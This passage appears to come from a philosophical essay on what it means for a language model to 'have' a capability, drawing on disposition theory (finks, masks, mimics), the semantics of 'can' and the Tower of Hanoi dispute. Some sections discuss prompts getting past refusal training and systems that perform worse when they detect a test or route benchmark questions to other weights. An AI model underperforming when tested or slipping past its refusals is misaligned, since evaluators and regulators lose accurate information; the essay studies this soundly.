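A prompt may also be so contrived that success under it shows little about the model's behaviour elsewhere, even when the model is attempting the task. Voudouris and colleagues make this complaint about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour. Because such tests cover a tiny, hand-picked part of the possible situations, they cannot distinguish what a system does only under contrived provocation from what it would do reliably across the situations that matter. The complaint also applies to Harding and Sharadin's definition if people take "can" to mean more than the best case. For claims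 about a deployed product, Harding and Sharadin use a narrower range of conditions. On a chat website, for instance, only the prompt may vary, because the user controls nothing else.

### What behaviour leaves open

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test uses only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs under all conditions. They suggest that understanding meaning and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. The test also requires changes that are irrelevant to the task, and some tasks may not have any. In translation, for example, any change to the sentence may call for a different translation.

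They also grant that a model's outputs may fit more than one explanation. A model that always outputs the right sum plus one might have a fault in its arithmetic, or it might add correctly and then alter the result.

They reply that the test is only one way of applying the definition, which depends on the best explanation of the output. To find that explanation, researchers may need to look inside the model and intervene on its internal states. For the model that is always off by one, they could look for a state that represents the correct sum. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues for putting behaviour first. It claims that even in paradigm cases, worries about whether findings carry over to realistic settings undermine the use of interpretability tools to attribute attitudes like belief to models. If the same worries apply to trying, looking inside the model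 may not settle the cases that behaviour leaves open.

People who disagree about whether a model has some capability may accept all the same test results and still differ over the best explanation of its output. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute over whether models have humanlike capacities or only match shallow patterns to disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Those disagreements matter little for addition but a great deal for a claim that a model can understand a story.

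### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin themselves raise the hardest case for the definition. Suppose that training from human feedback worked perfectly, so that a model never tried to produce hate speech under any prompt. They think it would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. But it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, just as Lehrer's man would take the candy if he chose to. In that case, the definition implies that the model still has the ability.

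The protocol gives no result here, because the evaluator discards every output and has none left to count. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether the conditional is true or false in such a case, because their notion of trying is so thin. If the definition needs repair, they would borrow the act-conditional analysis, which requires some practically available action by which the model would produce hate speech. They suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing it. For the perfectly trained model, that probability is practically zero, so the model lacks the ability.

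This gives the verdict Harding and Sharadin want, but it makes a capability depend partly on how likely the model is to attempt something, while the rest of the account keeps the two separate. It also makes availability a matter of degree. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of zero, so if the inference procedure samples from the whole vocabulary, every output has some chance of appearing. Perhaps an action with a probability of one in a thousand is available and one with a probability of one in a billion is not, but they don't propose a threshold. Someone who can run the model a billion times might reasonably want a different threshold from someone who asks it one question.

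UNIFORM raises a similar difficulty. Its outputs don't depend on the question, so it never tries to add, and the protocol gives no result for it either. The repaired definition treats UNIFORM as unable to add and the perfectly trained model as unable to produce hate speech. But the perfectly trained model may still have everything it needs to produce hate speech in its weights, while UNIFORM has nothing comparable for addition.

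Voudouris and colleagues can describe the difference because they require a disposition to have a causal basis in the system. They allow that a system may be capable of something dangerous that no ethically permissible test would reveal. For such cases, they suggest measuring how the system's success changes with difficulty on harmless tasks that share structural features with the dangerous one, then extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without loading it until it breaks. On this approach, a model that always refuses could still have the capability. They say the main difficulty is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks really share.

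## Finks, masks and mimics as models of blocked or faked capabilities

A model that refuses every request for a sum gives an evaluator no more correct answers than a model that never learned to add. Philosophers have argued for decades about similar cases among ordinary objects, such as a glass that would survive a blow only because of its packaging. They first used these cases to challenge both halves of the simple conditional analysis, which holds that a thing has a disposition if and only if it would manifest that disposition if the stimulus occurred.

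### The counterexamples

C. B. Martin published the best-known case in 1994. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live just in time. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, but it is dead as long as none does. The device also has a reverse cycle, which makes a live wire go dead at the moment of contact, so the wire is live but would not conduct if a conductor touched it. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, points out that a fast circuit-breaker does much the same thing, stopping the current after it starts to flow but before it can electrocute anyone.

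A fink changes the object itself, whereas a mask leaves the object unchanged and blocks the process that leads to the manifestation. Mark Johnston's example (1992) is a fragile glass protected by packing material. Alexander Bird (1998) called masks antidotes, after the kind that saves someone who has swallowed poison but doesn't make the poison any less poisonous. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate the difference with a household fire that could burn the building down. If the heat sets off sprinklers that put out the fire, the sprinklers are a fink. If the heat makes steel plates drop around the fireplace, the fire burns as fiercely as before but can't spread, so the plates are a mask.

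Lewis's styrofoam dish, an example he credits to Daniel Nolan, is a case of mimicry. When someone strikes the dish, it makes a distinctive sound, and the Hater of Styrofoam, who is within earshot, comes and tears it apart. The dish would end up broken if someone struck it, but most people would not call it fragile.

| Case | Has the disposition? | Would manifest it? | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
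| Dead wire with electro-fink | No | Yes | If it would manifest it, it has it |
| Live wire, reverse cycle | Yes | No | If it has it, it would manifest it |
| Packed glass | Yes | No | If it has it, it would manifest it |
| Poison taken with antidote | Yes | No | If it has it, it would manifest it |
| Dish near the Hater | No | Yes | If it would manifest it, it has it |

### Lewis's reformed analysis

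Lewis kept the conditional but added a requirement about the causal basis. Slightly simplified, his version is:

x is disposed at time t to M when C if and only if x has at t some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred at t and x kept B for long enough, C and x's having B would together cause x to M.

An intrinsic property is one that any perfect duplicate of the thing would share. Lewis uses the case of Willie to explain why B must be intrinsic. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist with a very big brother. Anyone who picks on Willie will regret it, but the disposition responsible belongs to his brother.

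The reformed analysis gives the right results for both wires. The live wire has free electrons, and if it kept that property when a conductor touched it, it would conduct, so it is live. In fact the device would take the property away, which makes the supposition far-fetched, but Lewis sees no reason not to consider far-fetched suppositions. The dead wire has no suitable property until the device supplies one, so it isn't live yet. Lewis also requires B to include everything in the thing itself that contributes to the effect. Otherwise a glass with half of the basis for fragility would count as fragile if a blow would supply the other half. (Fine-tuning raises the same question, since it may supply a missing part of the basis for a capability.)

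Masks still defeat this version. If someone struck the packed glass, it would keep its molecular structure and still not break. Mimics are also a problem for it. If someone struck the dish, it would keep the microstructure that produces its distinctive sound, and that microstructure would help cause it to break.

Lewis replied that such cases concern the meanings of particular words, not dispositions in general. If "poison" means something that kills when taken without its antidote, the antidote isn't a counterexample. If "fragile" means disposed to break through a certain direct and standard process, the dish isn't fragile, although with the Hater nearby it is disposed to end up broken if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions finds a tension in this reply. An unpacked duplicate of the glass is disposed to break when struck. If duplicates share their dispositions,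 as Lewis insists, then the packed glass has that disposition too, but his analysis implies that it doesn't.

Martin objects that adding "unless something interferes" to the conditional makes it empty, as Schrenk reports in *Antidotes for Dispositional Essentialism*. The list of possible interferers may be infinite, and they have only one thing in common, which is that they stop the disposition from manifesting. The conditional then means only that the wire would conduct unless it didn't. A claim that a model would succeed "with the right elicitation" is equally empty unless the evaluator can specify the right elicitation without mentioning success.

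In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser starts his own repair from an assumption people make when they ascribe dispositions, that the stimulus affects the response only by acting together with the causal basis. For a model, this would mean asking what it would output if a request for a sum triggered only the arithmetic and not, for example, a refusal. This question is clearer, but it assumes that the arithmetic and the refusal can be separated.

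### Filters and the packed glass

Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by denying that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. They hold that it is instead disposed to break when struck *without packing*, and it would break under those conditions. Choi likewise accepts that the dish near the Hater is disposed to break when struck. On this approach, an object has a disposition exactly when the corresponding conditional is true.

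One objection is that packing a glass then changes its dispositions without changing the glass. In *Improving bird's antidotes* (2003), Choi argues that Bird's cases succeed only with the added assumption that dispositions are intrinsic.

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman raised a different objection, and *Teleological Dispositions* contains a version of their example. A concrete block withstands any sledgehammer blow except one that lands on a single spot with exactly the right force. By chance, any blow in the next two seconds would land there with that force. The block would shatter if someone struck it now, but hardly anyone would call it disposed to shatter when struck. A model that solves a problem only when given one bizarre prompt resembles the block, even while someone happens to be typing that prompt.

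Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, adds that some masks only change the probability that a disposition manifests. Bubble wrap might cut the chance that a dropped glass breaks from 100% to 10%. "Disposed to break when dropped without bubble wrap" doesn't explain the one wrapped glass in ten that breaks anyway. The defender can specify the stimulus in more detail, such as the height of the drop and the hardness of the floor, but if the laws of nature involve chance, no amount of detail will determine every outcome.

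The defence has an awkward consequence for a model behind an output filter. Suppose a chat service deletes any answer that contains a sum. On Choi and Gundersen's account, the model in the service is not disposed to give sums when asked, but a copy with the same weights, run without the filter, would be. It seems better to say that the weights had the capability all along and that the filter masked it.

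The *product*, however, may really lack the capability. Handfield and Bird make a similar point with a pile of uranium above critical mass. If the radiation rises too far, a fail-safe outside the pile drops in boron rods, which absorb it. The uranium by itself is disposed to melt down, but the system made up of the uranium, the rods and a working fail-safe is not. So if a developer says her chat service cannot give instructions for some harmful task, and a critic says the model inside it can, both may be right.

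Only some filters are masks. An input filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model prevents the stimulus, much as locking a glass in a cupboard keeps it from being struck. Whether an output filter is a mask depends on what counts as the manifestation. If it is the model's own output, the model has already manifested its capability by the time the filter deletes the text, and the filter masks only the disposition to get the answer to the user. A filter that reads the text as it appears and halts the run partway is closest to the antidote, since it interrupts a process that has already begun. The service's logs would distinguish these cases by recording whether the request reached the model and what the model output before the filter acted.

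### Whether a thing's own properties can mask its disposition

Refusal training changes the weights, so any mask it creates is part of the model. Philosophers disagree about whether a mask can be part of the thing that has the disposition.

Handfield and Bird argue that an object lacks a disposition if what would block it is built into the object. In Lewis's paper, a sorcerer watches over a fragile glass, ready to make it unbreakable the moment anyone strikes it, and Lewis counts the glass as fragile until then. Handfield and Bird change the story so that the sorcerer enchants the glass in advance, giving it a property of its own that would remove its fragile structure on impact. They find it plausible that this glass is not fragile. They make the same case about masks with two men who drink milk. Joon is lactose intolerant and stays well by mixing the enzyme lactase into his drink. Jim's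 body makes its own lactase, and nobody would describe him as lactose intolerant with a built-in antidote.

Fara replies that some internal masks are temporary. A man who gets a stomach-ache from lemons may feel fine if he drinks milk first, and Fara holds that he still has the disposition while the milk is undigested. Handfield and Bird doubt that the milk is intrinsic to the man, but they are willing to restrict their claim to masks that are intrinsic and relatively permanent. Fara grants that an operation on the man's digestive tract would remove the disposition.

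Randolph Clarke defends intrinsic finks and masks. He imagines a strong man who acquires a property that saps his strength whenever he touches something heavy. Clarke also recalls playing American football when he was eight or nine, when he broke clear of the defenders and then dropped the ball. He thinks he was able to score, and that his tendency to drop the ball masked this ability. Lauren Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which people can swallow safely as long as the skin stays whole. Removing the skin wouldn't make the berry poisonous, because it already is. In *Superficial Dispositionalism* (2010), she argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks, and thinks typical dispositions are intrinsic, should accept intrinsic finks and masks.

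Choi answers that this lets in absurd dispositions. Aluminium has the kind of microstructure that disposes metals to rust, but it stays intact because the first oxidation forms a protective layer. If the strong man is still strong, then by the same reasoning aluminium is disposed to rust and the layer merely masks this disposition, and healthy birds are disposed to fall out of the sky.

Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, argues that ascribing two opposed dispositions to a thing is absurd only if both are strong and their circumstances coincide or one set falls within the other. He holds that "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a disposition until someone specifies the circumstances. A metallurgist may correctly say that a metal rod is disposed to break in her laboratory, where she works at 10 to 20 kelvin, but not in her kitchen. Dispositions also vary in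 strength. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the times someone provokes him. A bird that nearly always flies when unsupported cannot also be strongly disposed to fall in the same air, though it may well be disposed to fall in a vacuum. The young Clarke could be disposed both to score and to drop the ball, if scoring on 30% of runs is enough for the first disposition and fumbling on 20% is enough for the second.

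### What follows for a model that refuses

A refusal can't be a fink if "the model" means the weights. The weights stay the same while the model processes a prompt, so a request can't remove a property they had a moment earlier. The refusal must then reflect either an intrinsic mask or a disposition that training has changed.

For Handfield, Bird and Choi, the disposition has changed. The refusal belongs to the model and lasts until someone retrains the model, so a model that reliably declines exam questions isn't disposed to answer them. It may still be disposed to add when the question is plain, but that is a different disposition. A developer who accepts this view can truthfully say that training removed a capability, as long as she states the conditions. Even on this view, an instruction to refuse that she writes into the prompt can count as a mask, because it is outside the weights and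 someone can delete it.

For Clarke and Ashwell, the trained model may still have the capability, hidden the way the berry's skin hides its poison. Turyn (2026) similarly argues in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* that if neuroscientists manipulated someone's brain, they would mask the person's rational abilities.

Whether we say that the refusing model has the capability affects what a reader of a safety report will infer, even if both sides of the dispute expect exactly the same outputs. "The model cannot do this" suggests that a misuser would have to supply the missing skill, while "the model can do this but refuses" suggests that he would only have to get past the refusal. Kittle's conditions help to choose between these descriptions. The homework model described earlier got 57% of its sums right and gave no total for 40%, so with modest thresholds it can be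 disposed both to add and to decline in the same setting. A model that declines 99.9% of requests of some kind should not be called strongly disposed to comply with them. To show that it still has the capability, we would then need other circumstances in which it complies, or evidence that the causal basis is still there.

Without such evidence, "masked" is no better supported than "absent". Choi's aluminium example is a reason for caution, since any model would do more with different weights. In *Modal dispositionalism and necessary perfect masks*, Vetter and Busse ask how masks that make manifestation impossible would affect a theory that explains possibility by dispositions. A capability that no prompt, setting or intervention could ever bring out would not matter to a regulator, even if metaphysicians counted it as a capability.

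### Looking for the causal basis

Harding and Sharadin observe that refusal training changes the weights relatively little and that some prompts still get past it. These observations suggest that the capability's basis often survives, but neither comes from examining the computation itself. A more direct test would examine the model's internal states while it refuses to give 23 + 34.

If those states encoded 57, and encoded 58 when the tester changed 23 to 24, the model would be doing the sum and something would be stopping the result from reaching the output. This would closely resemble a poison acting in a body that contains the antidote. If the states encoded no sum during a refusal but did when the same weights received a plain question, the basis would be intact but inactive. If they encoded no sum under any prompt, but had before the refusal training, the training would probably have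 damaged the basis, and it would be misleading to say that the model "refuses".

These results would need checking. Researchers often read internal states with a probe, a small program trained to predict some quantity from those states. Both numbers are in the prompt, so a probe might add them itself. To guard against this, the tester could take a case where the model does answer, alter the state that seems to encode the sum, and see whether the answer changes to match.

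Even a clear result would leave open a philosophical question, which Handfield and Bird discuss in a paper on what makes it true that a person is following the rule for addition despite making mistakes. Martin and John Heil had proposed that such a person has a disposition to add and that something interferes with it. On their view, when Saul answers 456 to 189 + 277 because he forgot to carry, he is still disposed to answer 466. Handfield and Bird object that if the cause is Saul's own lasting poor memory, he has no such disposition. They then consider whether some *part* of Saul might have it, as the processor in a pocket calculator can add numbers too long for the display. But it is hard to justify choosing the processor alone rather than the processor with its limited memory. Without memory, what remains may only be able to add single digits, which isn't much like adding long numbers.

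The same challenge applies to anyone who finds an adding mechanism inside a refusing model and concludes that the model can add. But it seems weaker here, because a model doesn't need its tendency to refuse in order to add. Saul does need his memory, so ignoring it leaves out part of his ability. If researchers could suppress the refusals without giving the model any help with sums, and it then answered correctly, they would have a principled reason to treat the refusals as interference. If suppressing the refusals also made the model worse at arithmetic, the tendency to refuse and the ability to add would not be separate parts.

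### Memorised answers

A model that has memorised the answers to a test looks like a case of mimicry, since it produces the right outputs without the skill that people infer from them. But in the standard cases, the mimic is outside the object that seems to have the disposition. In Handfield and Bird's example, an iron cooking pot breaks when struck because someone has attached a grenade to it. The nearest equivalent for a model is a prompt that contains the answer, or a tool that looks it up. Memorised answers are in the model's weights, and philosophers who reject intrinsic masks tend to reject intrinsic mimics for the same reasons. On their view, the model really is disposed to output 57 when asked for 23 + 34, though it remains in doubt whether doing so counts as adding.

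Lewis contrasts fragility, which requires a direct and standard process, with being a lethal virus, which does not. HIV, in his slightly simplified account, kills by weakening the body's defences so that other pathogens do the damage, and everyone still calls it lethal. Some dispositional words thus require a particular process while others require only the result, and the same is true of capability words. "Can reason about causes" describes a process, so recalled answers to a published set of questions only mimic it. "Can give a user working instructions for a poison" describes a result, so a model that recites them from memory has that capability as fully as one that works them out.

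For words that describe a process, the tester can change the numbers, as in Harding and Sharadin's test for attempts. But failure on the new items doesn't prove that the earlier success came from recall, because the new items may be harder. The tester should therefore match the new items to the old ones for difficulty, for example by keeping the number of digits and carries the same.

### Systems that detect a test

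A system that does worse when it detects a test could be a case of masking or finking, depending on what the system is. If it is a fixed set of weights, signs of testing in the prompt change the output but leave intact whatever basis the capability has in the weights. The detection is then a mask, and an intrinsic one, because the tendency to respond to those signs is also in the weights. Philosophers who reject intrinsic masks would describe the model as disposed to succeed when there are no signs of a test and not disposed to when there are. This description is useful to evaluators because it makes clear that a test score doesn't carry over to ordinary use.

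If the system is a whole product, finks become possible. A service might detect questions from a well-known benchmark and send them to a weaker set of weights. The product would then lose the basis for its capability just when someone tested it, as Martin's live wire goes dead on contact in the reverse cycle. A service that sent benchmark questions to a stronger set would be like the dead wire that becomes live on contact. Its score would be real, but ordinary customers would be using a product without that capability.

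A tester would find a fink by recording which weights answered each question. To find a mask, the tester would give the same weights equally difficult tasks with and without signs of a test, and compare the success rates. Single answers are not enough, because a chancy disposition sometimes fails without any interference. Turyn distinguishes such failures from masks. When a fair coin lands heads, for example, its disposition to land tails has not been masked. Similarly, the model that outputs 57 about 84% of the time at a temperature of 1 will miss about one time in six when nothing interferes. If its rate fell to 50% whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluation, that would suggest a mask, even though half its answers would still be right.

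## How speakers use "can"

English speakers say "she can" and "she can't" about the same person and the same act, and they may be right both times. Lewis (1976), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel*, uses himself as the example. Compared with an ape, he can speak Finnish, because he has a human larynx and nervous system, but compared with a Finn he can't, because he never learned the language.

Lewis explains this by saying that something "can" happen if it is compossible with certain facts, meaning that it could happen while those facts hold. When he is compared with an ape, the relevant facts are about anatomy, and they allow him to speak Finnish. But when someone needs an interpreter, the relevant facts also include his lack of training, which rules it out. Switching to another word doesn't help, because the meanings of "able", "capacity" and "power" shift in the same way.

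The case of an untrained neural network is much like Lewis's. Someone who holds only its architecture fixed can truly say that it can translate Finnish, since some setting of the weights would let it do so, while someone who also holds the current weights fixed will say that it can't.

### Kratzer's semantics

The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, gave a general theory along these lines. On her account, "can" is short for "can, in view of such-and-such". "You can park here" is usually about the rules, and "she can lift 100 kilos" is about the woman's body, but the word has the same meaning in both. A listener works out whether "the model can X" is true in three steps:

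1. The context supplies a set of facts, such as the facts about the model's weights.
2. The listener considers every possibility in which all of those facts hold.
3. The sentence is true if the model does X in at least one of these possibilities. ("The model must X" is true if it does X in all of them.)

Each added fact can only remove possibilities, so a longer list of facts may make a true "can" claim false but never make a false one true. If the list includes the weights, the exact prompt and greedy decoding, only one output remains, and the model can do only what it actually does. Lewis describes fatalists as reasoning this way. In his example, he wasn't going to vote Republican in the next election, and a fatalist would argue that he couldn't, because it was already true in 1548 that he wouldn't. A critic who says that a model can't add because this prompt was bound to produce a wrong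 sum has also included too many facts.

Kratzer's definition fails when the things in view contradict each other, as two laws might. No possibility then satisfies them all, so the definition implies that nobody can do anything. She spends the second half of the article trying to avoid this result. The problem doesn't arise for ability, where the things in view are facts, but Garrett (2026) raises a different one that does apply to ability in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*. Lewis's lack of lessons doesn't *logically* rule out his speaking Finnish, since it is logically possible for a man to wake up fluent. A natural solution is to add laws of nature and facts of psychology to the things in view. *Contextualism and Ability* partly does this by adding that Lewis has no facility for new languages. Speakers never state the full list behind an ordinary "can't", which must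 be very long.

### Luck and control

Anthony Kenny argued in 1975 that ability is not any kind of possibility. His simplest examples are lucky successes. A hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once without having the ability to hit it. Kenny himself was never sure how to spell "seize", so he guessed, and he got it right half the time without being able to spell it. *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges* (Mandelkern 2024) quotes another case, in which Pope Pius XII addressed American servicemen in English by memorizing speeches an Irish priest had written. He spoke English to them without being able, in the normal sense, to speak it. These cases are a problem for the view that ability is a kind of possibility, because whatever actually happens is possible.

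Kenny allows that one success is sometimes enough to show an ability, if the task is too complicated to accomplish by luck. His example is pushing one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope. A single flawless proof from a language model would rule out luck in the same way, though the model might still be in the Pope's position.

Kenny's other argument uses a pack of cards. When someone asks him for a card that is either red or black, he can pick one. But he can't pick a red card on request, and he can't pick a black one on request either. On Kratzer's definition, this combination is impossible. If he can pick a red-or-black card, there is a possibility, compatible with the facts, in which he does so. In that possibility the card has a colour. If it is red, he can pick a red card, and if it is black, he can pick a black one. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the rule is

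◇(red or black) → (◇red or ◇black),

and it holds for possibility but apparently not for ability. A model that answers every multiple-choice question by picking a letter blindly is like Kenny with the cards. It can pick an answer on request, but it can't pick the right one.

Defenders of the possibility analysis have replies to both arguments. For the darts player, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a weaker logic, in which something can happen without counting as possible in the relevant sense. Mandelkern notes that this departs from the usual theory, which holds facts fixed. A lucky bullseye is compatible with all the facts, so the speaker would have to hold fixed something that isn't a fact. For the cards, Mark Brown proposed in 1988 that Kenny can do something if a set of possibilities is open to him and he does it in every possibility in the set. He has a set in which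 every card he draws is red or black, but none in which every card is red.

Kenny himself suggested separating possibility from action, so that "I can" means "it is possible that I bring it about that...". A person may bring it about that he holds a red-or-black card without bringing it about that he holds a red one. Schwarz keeps the possibility analysis by treating the "can" of ability as ambiguous between two kinds of possibility, and Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, offers a theory broadly compatible with the standard semantics. Mandelkern questions how widely Kenny's arguments apply, because Kenny tested "can bring it about that" instead of plain "can".

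When "can" expresses ability, it normally requires some control, and a single success in one possibility doesn't show control. UNIFORM, which picks every token at random, succeeds at every task in some possibility. A model would have control if its output followed the request, so that it gave red when asked for red and black when asked for black.

But "can't" implies more than a lack of control. In Mandelkern's later version of the Susie example, she hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, essentially at random. Many people would hesitate to say that she can hit it, but "Susie cannot hit a bullseye" also sounds wrong while she might still hit one. The same applies to a model that solves a problem once in a thousand samples. Saying that it can solve the problem suggests that a user could rely on it, while saying that it can't suggests that nobody will ever see a solution. A safety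 report that uses "cannot" because the success rate is low may therefore lead readers to think the model will never succeed.

### A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, researchers argued in public over whether "reasoning models", which write out long working before they answer, can really reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested several such models on puzzles. The best known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

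Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks and began to fail at about eight. With enough disks, every reasoning model tested fell to nearly zero accuracy. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test couldn't separate "cannot solve" from "choose not to enumerate exhaustively". When he asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right. He sees the question as "whether our evaluations can distinguish reasoning from typing". His reply calls for some caution, but its arguments still deserve checking one by one. He corrected an error in the first version and, according to The Decoder, later described the reply as a joke filled with errors.

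| What each side held fixed | Shojaee and colleagues | Lawsen |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | List every move | Write a program that prints the moves |
| Tools | None: the model writes out the moves | A computer has to run the program |
| Budget | Up to 64,000 tokens | Answers took under 5,000 tokens |
| Attempts | 25 per model at each puzzle size | Too few for firm statistics |
| Reliability | Share of lists with no illegal move that reach the goal | "Very high accuracy", with no figure |

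Much of the disagreement disappears once these conditions are explicit. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet can solve the 15-disk puzzle" may be true if it means writing a program that solves it, but it is false if it means listing the moves within 64,000 tokens, because the 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens each. The number of attempts doesn't explain the disagreement, because models still failed on the hardest puzzles when Shojaee and colleagues gave them several attempts and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded.

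Part of the dispute is about the puzzles rather than the meaning of "can". Lawsen points out that the Apple team's River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat, have no solution for six or more pairs. Nobody can solve an impossible puzzle, so "the model can't solve it" is true in those cases but gives no information about the model. This objection doesn't account for failures on solvable versions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failure with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

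The other open question is why the models fail to list the moves for eight or ten disks. Lack of room can't be the whole explanation, since the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen himself calculates that the moves for 12 disks would fit. He suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and he cites an output in which a model stops "to avoid making this too long". *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a later test with a 30,000-token budget in which no answer reached the limit. This is evidence against a hard limit as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out that models stop before they need to.

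The errors are better evidence against Lawsen's explanation. A model that stopped out of caution would leave a correct but incomplete list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues instead describe errors within the proposed solutions, at around move 100 for ten disks. They also analysed only answers in the requested format, which may have excluded many openly abbreviated ones.

A constant error rate would explain some of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 31 moves without error about 73% of the time, but 255 moves only about 8% of the time. However, a constant error rate wouldn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error earlier with twelve disks, before move 50, than with ten.

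Giving the models the algorithm didn't help them either. Together with Lawsen's programs, this suggests that the models knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps. Both sides could accept that and still disagree about "reason", because they may disagree about whether faithful execution is part of reasoning or just typing. Lawsen's evidence for understanding also has a weakness, since the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall. These results are for models from 2025, and later ones may do better.

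Lawrence Chan, whom Lawsen thanks for comments, also asked, in a remark quoted by The Decoder, why the language model should be judged alone when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter. If "it" in "it can solve the puzzle" includes the interpreter, writing a program is a way of solving the puzzle. Including the interpreter changes both what the sentence is about and which facts are relevant to "can".

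### Whether a claim that shifts can be wrong

If the meaning of "can" depends on context, a developer might seem able to escape refutation by revising what she meant after each failure. For example, she announces that her model can solve the ten-disk puzzle. When a customer gets a wrong list of moves, she says she meant that the model can solve it with a code interpreter. When that fails too, she says she meant with a better prompt.

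Each version of a "can" claim has its own truth conditions. "With an interpreter, the model solves the puzzle in at least nine attempts out of ten" could easily be false, and a tester could find out in an afternoon. If it is false and a developer then changes the conditions, she makes a new claim, and the old one remains false. Lewis makes a similar point about Tim, a time traveller who is aiming a rifle at his own grandfather in 1921. Tim can kill him relative to Tim's skill and clear line of fire, but not relative to the fact that his grandfather lived until 1957. Lewis accepts either answer but insists that the speaker choose one and use it consistently.

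This reply assumes that people can tell which facts the original claim held fixed. Lewis admits that context sometimes doesn't settle this well enough. A listener in a conversation can ask, but readers of a published report, such as buyers and safety officials, may each assume that different facts were held fixed.

A "can" statement with no stated conditions is still definitely true or false if every reasonable way of filling them in gives the same answer. "UNIFORM can add" is false under all of them. But "the model can add", said of the invented model that fails on most of the apple stories, is true under some and false under others, so there is no single claim to check until someone states the conditions.

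The developer could reply that she meant *some* conditions or other. Harding and Sharadin trace this orthodox reading to Lewis and Kratzer, but on Lewis and Kratzer's accounts the context picks out particular facts, while on the orthodox reading any background conditions will do. That makes the claim more definite, but no list of failures can refute it. The worry about unassailable claims therefore applies far more to this reading than to context-sensitivity.

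## General ability, specific ability and opportunity

A concert pianist on a train can play the piano, in the sense that she trained for years and would play well if she had one in front of her. In another sense she can't, because the train has no piano. Philosophers say she has the general ability to play, which she keeps even when she has no chance to use it, but lacks the specific ability to play here and now. On the usual view, a specific ability consists of a general ability and an opportunity.

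Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, quotes Alfred Mele (2003), who writes that he is able to golf, though he hasn't for years, but that he can't golf just now because he is in his office, which is too small for a golf course. Kittle also discusses Austin's observation that "can" sometimes means only that someone has the opportunity. For example, "He is able to apply for a British passport" may be true of a British citizen who could never fill in the form correctly.

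A claim that a chat service "can book flights" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the model would handle a booking well if somebody connected it to an airline, or that the service has such a connection, or both.

### Which kind of ability comes first

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who identify abilities with dispositions tend to treat general ability as basic and define specific ability by adding a condition such as opportunity. Maier (2013), in *The Agentive Modalities*, starts instead from an agent's options, meaning what is open to her in a given situation. On his view, for a pianist to have the general ability to play is for playing to be an option for her in a wide range of situations. A successful test run of a model would then be a sample of the general ability itself. If general ability is basic, the run is instead evidence of an underlying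 property, presumably in the weights, that explains the success.

Some people seem able to do something now that they can't do in general, which challenges the view that general ability is basic. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, describes a child holding a firecracker and a lighter that is unusually easy to use. She can't work most lighters, so she lacks the general ability to light firecrackers, but she could light this one. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, imagines failing to clear a five-foot bar in nearly all circumstances but reliably clearing it whenever one lucky set of circumstances recurs.

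Jaster answers that general and specific abilities are essentially the same kind of thing. Both consist in succeeding in a large enough share of the possible situations in which the agent intends to act. For a general ability, these situations must match the actual one only in the agent's stable features, most of them intrinsic. For a specific ability, they must also match it in features of her present circumstances, such as the easy lighter.

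Kittle keeps the usual definition by separating opportunity from range. He imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to one particular song, and Margot, who can do it with any music. Neither can do it in silence, but both keep their abilities on a day when no music is playing. They differ because Margot's ability covers more circumstances, not because she has more opportunity. The child with the lighter likewise has a general, though narrow, ability to light firecrackers with lighters of that sort. A model that solves a puzzle only when the prompt has one exact format is like Marvin, and it keeps its narrow ability even when nobody is using that format.

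An ability can be defined so narrowly that it becomes absurd. Kittle accepts that a mediocre tennis player may have a genuine ability to beat a grand slam champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill, but this doesn't imply an ability to beat champions in general. A developer who reports a score obtained under very favourable conditions, without mentioning them in the headline, invites readers to infer a general ability from a narrow one.

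### How much of the situation counts

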